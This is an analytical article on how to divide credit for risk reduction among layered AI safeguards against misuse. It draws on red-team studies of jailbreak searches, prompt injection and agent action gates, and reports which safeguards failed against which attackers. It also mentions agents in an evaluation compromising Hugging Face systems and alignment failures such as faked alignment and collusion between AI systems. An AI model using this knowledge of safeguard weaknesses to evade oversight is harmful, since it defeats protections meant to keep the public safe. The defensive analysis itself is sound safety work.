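# Dividing the credit for risk reduction among layered AI safeguards

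## Safeguard layers and the risk they remove together

Companies that build large AI models use several safeguards to protect them against misuse. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use separate programs to screen its inputs and outputs, and restrict who may use its most sensitive abilities. Each protection is a safeguard layer, and the layers deployed together make up the stack. The harms at issue are severe, above all help with biological weapons and attacks on critical computer systems. A stack that works removes some of the risk of those harms. It is harder to determine how much of that reduction to credit to each layer, because layers overlap, depend on one another, and sometimes do nothing until a second layer is in place.

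Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries call layered safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the approach with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. They give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if the techniques always fail at the same time, they fail together one time in ten. Testing each technique separately would give the same results in both cases, even though the combined failure rates differ by a factor of a billion. Such tests therefore cannot establish how much risk the layers remove together, let alone how to divide the credit among them.

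### Three families of layer

Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes training Astra not to produce prohibited biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. The training includes practice against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days earlier, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

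Classifiers are separate models that assess a conversation and can block it. Anthropic runs them on its Claude models' inputs and outputs in real time to stop work such as malware development, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message involves biology or cybersecurity, and if so, a slower reasoning model determines whether the response falls into a prohibited category. Another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the reply until a second check finishes.

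Access controls determine who can use which model abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Account bans are also access controls, since they limit who can use the model.

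These layers act at different points between a person's intention and the harm. Someone who wants to do damage first needs an account, and identity checks or vetting may stop them there. They then write a request, which an input classifier can block. If it passes, the model writes a reply, which refusal training shapes. An output classifier then screens the reply before it reaches the user. A serious attempt will usually take many exchanges, and between them offline monitoring can detect a suspicious pattern and the developer can suspend the account. The developer has little control over what the person then does with the answers in a laboratory or on somebody else's network.

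These families of safeguards interact. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and its trusted-access programmes loosen some classifier restrictions for vetted users. An access control can thus act partly by changing the settings of other layers.

### Risk and attack success rate

Risk here means the expected harm from a stated threat over a stated period, which is the sum of each harmful outcome's probability multiplied by its size. Residual risk is what remains with a given set of safeguards in place. Anthropic has used a similar definition for the risk from a model's own misaligned behaviour, "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from such behaviour, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Each part of that total is the probability that the problem occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does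 and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this factoring as an accounting identity but doubts that it is much use, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. The same doubt applies to risk figures for misuse.

Developers and researchers can measure the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. The attacks insert malicious instructions into the user's message or into one of those documents. One layer screens the user's input, one keeps retrieved text from overriding the operator's instructions, and one audits the output. Across three models and 5,080 benign and adversarial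 samples, the attack success rate fell from 71.4% to 11.3%. The assumed attacker was an outsider who could not access the model's internals but could send unlimited queries and plant documents.

That is an 84% fall in attack success. Risk would fall by the same proportion only if real attackers resembled the test set in their methods, persistence and aims, and if the average harm per successful attack stayed the same. Test sets are rarely built to resemble real traffic. For one of its jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts against earlier GPT models, and it warns that those earlier models' low scores on the prompts do not represent their performance in production. In the same section of the system card, OpenAI tests the model with the production classifiers off, so the results describe only one layer of the safeguards.

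Repeated attempts can raise risk well above the rate for a single attempt. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accounts for this in another test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. But one success may achieve very little. OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so the company is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer. An attack success rate is good evidence about which of two sets of safeguards better resists a particular set of attacks. Estimating risk from it requires assumptions about the attackers, and those assumptions can affect the estimate more than the measured rate does.

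### Configurations and removed risk

A configuration is any subset of the layers switched on, from none to the full stack. Write *R*(S) for the residual risk when the layers in the set S are on, and *R*(∅) for the risk when none is. The removed risk is then

v(S) = *R*(∅) − *R*(S).

By definition v(∅) is zero, and v of the full stack is the total that any division of credit starts from.

Each layer can be on or off, so *n* layers have 2ⁿ configurations. The total therefore depends on what counts as one layer. The Astra system card describes refusal training, classifiers on internal activity, a topical classifier, a reasoning monitor for misuse, a monitor for misaligned behaviour, account enforcement and trusted access. Counting these as seven layers gives 128 configurations, while grouping them into three families gives 8. A 2026 Anthropic risk report lists classifier guards, offline monitoring,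 access controls and a bug bounty programme as separate mitigations for chemical and biological weapons, which would give 16 configurations.

Nobody has filled in such a table with actual risks for a deployed frontier model, though an incident occasionally provides evidence about one cell. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disabled its production safeguards as part of the testing procedure. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards would have prevented the incident. If that is right, it is evidence about the safeguards as a group, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit among them.

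Anthropic came upon data for a different combination of safeguards when its biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. A later automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This does not show that the classifiers remove no risk, because the contractors were a different population from the public, and a malicious contractor would have had to find out that the filter was off. The episode covers one configuration with one set of users, whereas v(S) compares configurations facing the same threat.

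Comparing deliberately different products has a similar drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. But Mythos relaxes some of Fable's safeguards and adds customer vetting, so comparing harm under the two would mix the effects of both changes.

Even if somebody had the whole table of v(S), the risk reduction from each set of layers S, an attribution method would turn it into one number per layer. Leave-one-out credit uses the full stack and the configurations with a single layer missing. First-in credit uses each layer on its own, and the Shapley value averages a layer's added contribution over every order in which the layers could be added. Three layers have seven values of v(S) besides the zero for no layers, and an attribution reduces these to three, so stacks that behave quite differently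 can end up with identical figures.

A claim about how much each layer contributes is incomplete without a rule for dividing the credit. Ahmed and colleagues removed layers in turn and concluded that the combined effect of their defence exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. That comparison depends on whether "individual contribution" means the risk reduction a layer achieves alone or the reduction lost when it is removed. For the same defence, one sum can exceed the total while the other falls below it.

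### Why anyone wants a figure for each layer

Most people who ask for such figures are deciding whether to keep or add a layer, or how to justify its drawbacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company added its monitor for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's external work that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". Safeguards can also stop legitimate work. Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, and Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that involve writing one under its standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

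*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A company can count the legitimate requests it stops blocking. The added risk is whatever the old blocks removed that the remaining safeguards do not, so it depends on the rest of the stack.

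Testing a whole configuration also does not show how much each safeguard contributes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. These numbers help a customer or regulator compare the two systems, but before spending more on the model's training or the monitors around it, OpenAI would need to know how much of the gain came from each.

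### Three standard cases

The methods are easier to compare on small invented examples than on real stacks. Each of the three examples below has two layers, A and B, and 100 units of risk when both are off. The units are arbitrary amounts of expected harm, and attackers behave the same way whatever safeguards they meet. Each entry is v(S), the risk removed.

| Layers switched on | Independent barriers (A: classifier; B: access controls) | Duplicates (A and B: two classifiers that catch the same attacks) | Prerequisite pair (A: detecting abuse; B: being able to ban the abuser) |
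|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B only | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| A and B | 98 | 90 | 90 |

The classifier alone lets through a tenth of the risk, and access controls alone let through a fifth. If the barriers are independent, so that neither affects how well the other works, together they let through a fiftieth, or 2 units out of 100. Alone, they would remove 90 and 80 units. Those amounts add up to more than the 98 units the layers remove together, and to more than the 100 units there were to remove. The layers therefore interact if we measure the units of risk removed, but not if we measure the fraction let through.

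Two identical safeguards fail on exactly the same requests, and two classifiers trained on the same examples might fail on nearly the same ones. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

In the prerequisite pair, detection alone changes nothing because nobody can act on it, and the power to ban is useless until someone has been identified to ban. In practice, detection has some value of its own. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes finding and disrupting malicious operations, and using what the company learned to strengthen its safeguards. But the dependence also occurs in practice. The setting that turned off the biological classifiers for Anthropic's contractors also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer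 who could have acted on them.

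## How layers overlap, depend on each other and fail together

In the first two standard cases, the layers together remove less risk than the sum of what each removes alone, while in the prerequisite pair they remove more. This gap is the interaction between the layers, and we can measure it by subtraction or by division.

On the point scale, the interaction is the risk two layers remove together minus their two first-in credits, the amounts each removes when it is the only layer on:

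point interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B).

On the factor scale, a configuration's reduction factor is the risk with no layers divided by the risk that remains. A layer that cuts risk from 100 units to 10 has a factor of 10. The interaction is the joint factor divided by the product of the separate factors. A result of 1 means no interaction. Below 1, the layers together reduce risk less than their separate factors predict, and above 1 they reduce it more.

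| Standard case | Interaction in points | Interaction as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 98 − 90 − 80 = −72 | 50 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1 |
| Duplicates | 90 − 90 − 90 = −90 | 10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 |
| Prerequisite pair | 90 − 0 − 0 = +90 | 10 ÷ (1 × 1) = 10 |

On both scales, duplicates fall short when combined and the prerequisite pair gains, but the scales give different results for the independent barriers. The 72 missing units are harm that either barrier would have stopped by itself, so adding the two first-in credits counts them twice. When layers only filter, and an attack has to pass every one of them, the point interaction equals minus the harm that both would have stopped, so it can't be positive. A positive interaction requires something other than filtering, such as a detector whose alerts let somebody ban an account.

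Even when layers are independent, the credit each one gets in units of risk removed can depend on their order. The classifier removes 90 units if it comes first but 18 if access controls are already on. Its credit measured as a factor is the same in either order, because it stops nine tenths of what reaches it and so divides the risk by 10.

Point credits are the same in any order only if the layers stop entirely different attacks. Suppose a biology classifier removes 50 of the 100 units of risk and a cybersecurity classifier removes another 40. Together they remove 90, so there is no interaction in points. Their separate reduction factors, 2 and 1.67, multiply to 3.3, but the actual joint factor is 10, so there is an interaction of 3 in factors. Two layers that each remove some risk always interact on at least one of these scales, so anyone who reports that two safeguards "don't interact"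 has to name the scale.

Points measure the harm itself, but factors are much better for showing whether two layers share weaknesses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself and 1.3% when combined with one judge, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Per hundred actions, the point interactions are similar, at −84 for the two judges and −77 for the rules and the judge, but the factor interactions are 0.21 and 1.1. Adding the second judge roughly halves what the first one misses, whereas adding the rules cuts it by a factor of eight.

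These calculations need results for each layer alone and for the layers together. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested two families of defence one at a time. It acknowledges that this design cannot separate interactions from additive effects, and that measuring interactions would require testing every combination of layers.

### Joint failure and correlation

The usual case for layering multiplies the layers' miss rates, which, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, is right only if they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, begin with the more general formula for two layers that face the same attack:

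P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and p₁p₂ is the share that both would miss if they were independent. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is positive if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if each layer tends to stop what the other lets through. The square root converts this correlation into a share of attacks. It is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, which measure how much each layer's hits and misses vary.

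For the independent barriers, the miss rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.1 and 0.2, and ρ is 0. The formula gives 0.02, so 2 of the 100 units remain. For the duplicates, both miss rates are 0.1 and ρ is 1. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the second classifier adds nothing.

Small correlations between layers' failures matter most when each layer rarely fails. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would miss about eleven in 10,000. An evaluation with a few hundred test attacks could easily fail to detect a correlation that small.

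The correlation also can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. A layer that misses 10% of attacks and one that misses 20% can't fail on exactly the same attacks, so their correlation can't exceed 0.67. At that level, every attack that passes the better layer also passes the worse one, and the pair misses 10%. Because this maximum depends on the miss rates, correlations are hard to compare between different pairs of layers. Even when the correlation is positive, the pair does better than the first layer alone as long as the second stops something the first lets through.

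### Correlation without a shared flaw

The failures of two safeguards can be correlated even when the safeguards have nothing in common, because more capable attackers are more likely to get past both. Correlated failure therefore does not prove that two safeguards have the same defect.

Suppose 80 of the 100 units of risk come from casual attackers and 20 from determined ones. A classifier stops 95% of casual attacks and 50% of determined ones. Access controls stop all casual attacks and no determined ones. Within each group, the two layers work independently, and attackers don't change their approach in response to them, which would alter the miss rates.

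| Source of risk | No layers | Classifier only | Access controls only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual attackers | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Determined attackers | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total residual risk | 100 | 14 | 20 | 10 |

The classifier misses 14% overall and access controls miss 20%. If these misses were independent, 2.8 units of risk would get past both layers, but the residual risk is 10. The correlation between the misses is about 0.52, although neither layer affects the other and they share no defect. The misses are correlated because only determined attackers get past the access controls, and the classifier stops only half of their attacks.

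The mixture of attacks also affects which improvements are worth making. If the developer improved the classifier until it stopped every casual attack, the risk left by the classifier alone would fall from 14 units to 10. With access controls also in place, the improvement would make no difference, because they already stop those attacks. A specialised monitor that stops 75% of the determined attacks but none of the casual ones would remove only 15 units by itself, compared with the classifier's 86. Combined with the access controls, however, the monitor would leave only 5 units, half of what the classifier leaves with them.

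The theory behind this example comes from reliability engineers, who worked it out decades ago. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini considered two intrusion detectors watching the same network. The probability that both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. In the mixed-attacker example, the product contributes 2.8 units and the covariance 7.2. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If failures are independent within each type, multiplying the miss rates for each type and adding the results gives the correct total, which in the example is 80 × 0.05 × 0 plus 20 × 0.5 × 1, or 10. They also recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others,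 which can even make the correlation negative.

The same problem arises when separate teams write versions of a critical program, hoping the versions won't all contain the same bugs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. In the model, the teams work completely independently, but some inputs are harder to handle than others. The probability that two versions both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one invented example, a single version fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate for independent failures.

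The same review describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found this pattern in real programs. They ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. This average was a poor guide to any particular combination, because some of the voting systems did worse than the best single versions.

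### Seven safeguards, attacked separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how far this theory applies to AI safeguards. They placed seven layers around two open-weight language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Two layers look for unusual text in the prompt. Another is a guard model, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks prompts and replies. Two more are probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity at different depths. The sixth layer is a system prompt that encourages refusal. The seventh runs several slightly altered copies of each request and follows the majority of the responses.

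Alotaibi and Ahmed then used an automated genetic search, which keeps and recombines its most promising prompts, to attack the model. The search had information about the defence it faced. They ran it three times, with different random seeds, for each of 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, making 300 attempts per configuration. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded against Vicuna in 74% of attempts. The guard model alone reduced that to 3%, and the voting layer alone reduced it to 65%. None of the other five layers had a clear effect on its own.

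They argue that people who discuss "failing together" mix up three quantities:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability.* The attacker targets each safeguard separately, with prompts made for it, and the researcher asks whether the same harmful behaviours get past both.
- *Prompt-level co-failure.* Both safeguards receive the same prompt. The joint-failure formula describes this quantity.
- *Assembled-stack residual.* The attacker targets the whole stack, and the researcher records how often it succeeds.

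None of these determines the others. For instance, two safeguards might both be vulnerable on the same behaviour but to different prompts, and each would block the prompts that get past the other.

For the first quantity, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. These are not good evidence of serious shared weaknesses, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found an average correlation of 0.620 between repeat runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards in place. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind the baseline.

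Most of the correlation came from differences in how readily the model produces each harmful behaviour. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Easy behaviours play the same role as determined attackers in the invented example. On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, the adjustment removed only 34%, but the attack rarely succeeded there, and the baseline correlation varied too much between pairs of runs (from 0.171 to 0.504) for a useful comparison. The safeguards do fail together, but we can't tell from this experiment whether any particular pair of designs is responsible.

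The correlation between layers reflected inactivity more than shared weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every Vicuna safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes blocked none of them, so on these prompts both behaved like the unprotected model, and their correlation was 1. Two more layers blocked 7 and 30 prompts. All four had thresholds set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. Without the unprotected model's results, a reader could easily mistake two layers that never act for two layers with the same weakness.

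The third quantity matters most to a developer. The table gives the share of behaviours that the attack achieved on Vicuna. The predicted figure is the share that got past every layer when each layer faced a separate attack.

| Layers switched on | Predicted from the parts | Measured on the assembled stack | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
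| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Deeper probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and voting layer | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack let through 10 percentage points more than predicted from the layers' individual results. On Llama-2, the same stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, so the second layer added cost but no measurable protection. The six layers together did better than the best single layer among them, by about 7 points. With all seven layers, the guard model was so effective that the differences are too small to interpret.

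Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the layers, but luck in the searches could produce a gap of similar size. The prediction counts a behaviour only if the attack succeeded in every separate run, so one unlucky search is enough to exclude it. For example, if two runs against no safeguards each have a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, the joint-failure formula implies that both succeed on 67% of behaviours. Using 67% as the prediction would understate the true rate by 7 points, even though there are no layers to interact. The shortfalls for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. With six separate runs, an unlucky search is more likely to exclude a behaviour. The comparison with the strongest single layer doesn't have this problem, so it is the more secure result.

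Together, the six layers fall short of one prediction based on their separate effects but exceed another. Measured from the unprotected rate of 74%, their separate reductions add up to about 10 points, but the full stack removed about 17. The interaction is therefore slightly positive by the first-in definition, though sampling error could explain a difference of this size.

The layers interacted most clearly in refusing harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested one at a time, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Harmless prompts are not optimised, so luck in a search cannot explain the gap, which was the same in all three runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the refusal prompt and the voting layer, which change what the model generates rather than only allowing or blocking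 requests. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second, harder set of harmless prompts, the stack refused 99.5%, compared with 90% for the layers taken separately.

Credit for individual layers also depended heavily on the attacker. A second attack used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its prompts. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the genetic search and succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards.

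| Layer | Success of the genetic search | Success of the prompt-rewriting attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt only | 75% | 7% |

The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate by a factor of about 25 but barely reduced the second attack's. The refusal prompt had no effect on the genetic search and cut the second attack's success rate by a factor of three. An evaluation that used only one of these attacks would have given nearly all the credit to a layer that did little against the other. Reports of one layer's contribution should therefore name the attacker, the model and the stack of safeguards.

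These rates should not be applied to frontier systems. They come from Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, small models from 2023, while production stacks like the one around OpenAI's Astra protect far more capable systems. The tests also used only single-message attacks, included no account bans or identity checks, and relied on an automated grader to decide which replies were harmful. Even when that grader's repeated judgements were unanimous, a human annotator disagreed with about a fifth of them.

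Correlation between failures is probably also hard to measure for AI safeguards, and it gets harder as safeguards improve, because it can only be estimated when layers fail fairly often. All seven layers on Llama-2 let through none of 300 attempts, so that result can't be used to estimate how the layers fail together.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

Combining layers that work in different ways should reduce shared failures, and Anthropic has some evidence that this helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information from a model. One detector was a probe on the model's internal activity, and the other two were external classifiers of different sizes. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores correlated less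 with the small classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two classifiers, which gave only a modest gain over using one classifier.

This result is more encouraging for probes than Alotaibi and Ahmed's, whose probes blocked none of the prompts from the genetic search on Vicuna. The difference may arise because Anthropic used a fixed collection of exchanges, while the genetic search targeted each probe directly. Low correlation between layers on a fixed test set doesn't rule out an attack that defeats both.

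Yang's comparison also supports mixing mechanisms, with the same caveat that no attacker adapted to the gates. When Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between pairs of AI judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang does not call the rules and judges independent, because the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate dependence. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss.

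A layer needs to be strong as well as different from the others. On a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 53%. Even if its misses were independent of its partner's, such a layer would let through about half of what the partner missed. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth. The new rules caught nothing that the stacks of three judges had missed, because the judges already stopped the cases that the rules newly covered. Testing the rule layer alone would have shown a real improvement, but the risk removed by the whole stack stayed the same.

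A layer can also raise a risk it was not meant to affect. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models, each with defences against one type of problem, such as harmful content, biased answers or leaks of private data. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence changed another risk by a statistically significant amount, and most of those changes were increases. Almost all the defences altered the model through training or editing, so the finding bears more on refusal training than on external classifiers. A removed-risk figure v(S) covers one stated threat, so the same layer could have a positive figure for one threat and a negative figure for another.

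Dung and Mai ask a similar question about a different danger, that a capable AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They compare seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

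- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on a bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

The two methods that use AI supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion between systems. The remaining failure mode is that developers may be unwilling to spend money or give up performance for safety. All three methods do well here because they require little of either. If one of the shared conditions occurs, a developer who uses all three methods has something closer to duplicates of one layer than to three separate layers.

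Other combinations look better in Dung and Mai's table. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns behind a behaviour. It is vulnerable to early deception but avoids several of debate's weaknesses, and dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that Dung and Mai clearly assign to both. They therefore recommend more research on combining the two. Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, is the only technique they consider not vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. They expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it.

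Dung and Mai based this comparison on arguments and earlier research, not experiments, and describe it as highly exploratory. Some entries are open to dispute even within the paper. Its table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI assistants, as not subject to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is also not enough to calculate how correlated their failures are. That requires estimates of how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it holds, which nobody has for AI systems more capable than today's.

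## Crediting a layer with what is lost when it is removed

The most direct way to credit a layer is to switch it off, leave everything else running and see how much risk comes back. Write N for the full stack and *i* for the layer in question. Its leave-one-out credit is

v(N) − v(N without *i*).

Both terms start from the risk with no layers, so that starting point cancels, and the credit equals the residual risk without the layer minus the residual risk with it. A developer with seven layers therefore needs risk estimates for only 8 of the 128 configurations: the full stack and the seven with one layer missing. The developer never has to estimate the risk of a model with no protection.

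| Standard case | Removed by the full stack | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum of credits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent barriers | 98 | 98 − 80 = 18 | 98 − 90 = 8 | 26 |
| Duplicates | 90 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 0 |
| Prerequisite pair | 90 | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 − 0 = 90 | 180 |

The credits don't add up to the total in any of the three cases. With the independent barriers, neither layer gets credit for the 72 units that either would stop, because removing one leaves the other to stop them. With the duplicates, either layer would stop all 90 units, so neither gets any credit. In the prerequisite pair, removing either layer loses all 90 units, so the sum counts the same reduction twice.

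For two layers, the sum of the credits always equals the total plus the point interaction. That gives 98 − 72 for the independent barriers, 90 − 90 for the duplicates and 90 + 90 for the prerequisite pair. Reliability engineers calculate the interaction in the same way and call it joint reliability importance. Borgonovo's *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* explains that a positive value means one component matters more when the other works perfectly, and a negative value means it matters less.

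Rescaling the credits to add up to 100% does not solve the problem. The classifier would get 69% and the access controls 31%, which looks like a complete division of the credit but is based on only 26 of the 98 units. For the duplicates, rescaling would require dividing zero by zero.

### A credit of zero

Each duplicate classifier has a credit of zero, and a developer could remove either one without increasing risk. Removing both would bring back 90 units of risk. Once one is gone, the other's credit rises from 0 to 90, so a list of leave-one-out credits is valid for only one removal, and the developer has to recalculate it before the next.

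Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) report a real case of this in *SAFESHIELD*. They built a series of checks around a small language model and sent it 400 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with and without the checks on its input and output.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Both checks on | 0.25% |
| Input check off | 6.75% |
| Output check off | 0.25% |
| Both checks off | 16.5% |

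The input check has a leave-one-out credit of 6.5 percentage points and the output check has none, although together they cut attack success by 16.25 points. Without the input check, the output check cuts attack success from 16.5% to 6.75%. The output check's zero credit depends partly on the benchmark, which, as Zhou and colleagues point out, mainly tests attacks that arrive in the request itself. With the input check on, one attack in 400 succeeded whether the output check was on or off, so the test could easily have missed a true credit of a few tenths of a point.

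The nuclear industry had the same problem with its importance measures, which engineers use to rank the parts of a plant by their effect on risk. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, noted that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a group can be significant for risk even if none of its members is. The remedy for AI safeguards is simple in principle. If a decision affects two layers, the developer should test the stack with both removed.

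Leave-one-out credit also assumes that the remaining layers keep working as they did in the test. Suppose each of the duplicate classifiers is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the other. One classifier then leaves 10.9 units of risk on average and two leave about 10.0, so the credit of the second rises from 0 to about 0.9. That is small compared with 90, but it is the reason for having a backup, and it does not show up in a test where everything works.

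### Risk achievement worth

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined a component's risk achievement worth to help engineers decide which parts of a nuclear plant most need maintenance. The engineer assumes that the component has failed, recalculates the plant's risk, and divides the result by the present risk. Leave-one-out credit subtracts the present risk instead of dividing by it, a version that the 1983 report also gave, according to *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018).

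For the independent barriers, removing the classifier raises the residual risk from 2 units to 20, a ratio of 10, and removing the access controls raises it from 2 to 10, a ratio of 5. The product of these ratios is 50, the factor by which the two barriers together reduce risk. Independent layers' credits therefore multiply to the total reduction when credit is measured on the factor scale. The credits still don't match the total in the other two cases. The duplicates each have a ratio of 1, although together they cut risk tenfold. The prerequisite layers each have a ratio of 10, and the product of 100 is ten times the actual reduction.

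The ratio can also vary less than the difference when the rest of the stack changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model cut the genetic search's success rate by 71 percentage points when used alone, while removing it from the seven-layer stack raised the rate by only 55 points. In both cases, the success rate was about 25 times higher without the guard model than with it, though these factors are rough because fewer than ten attacks succeeded in each configuration that included it.

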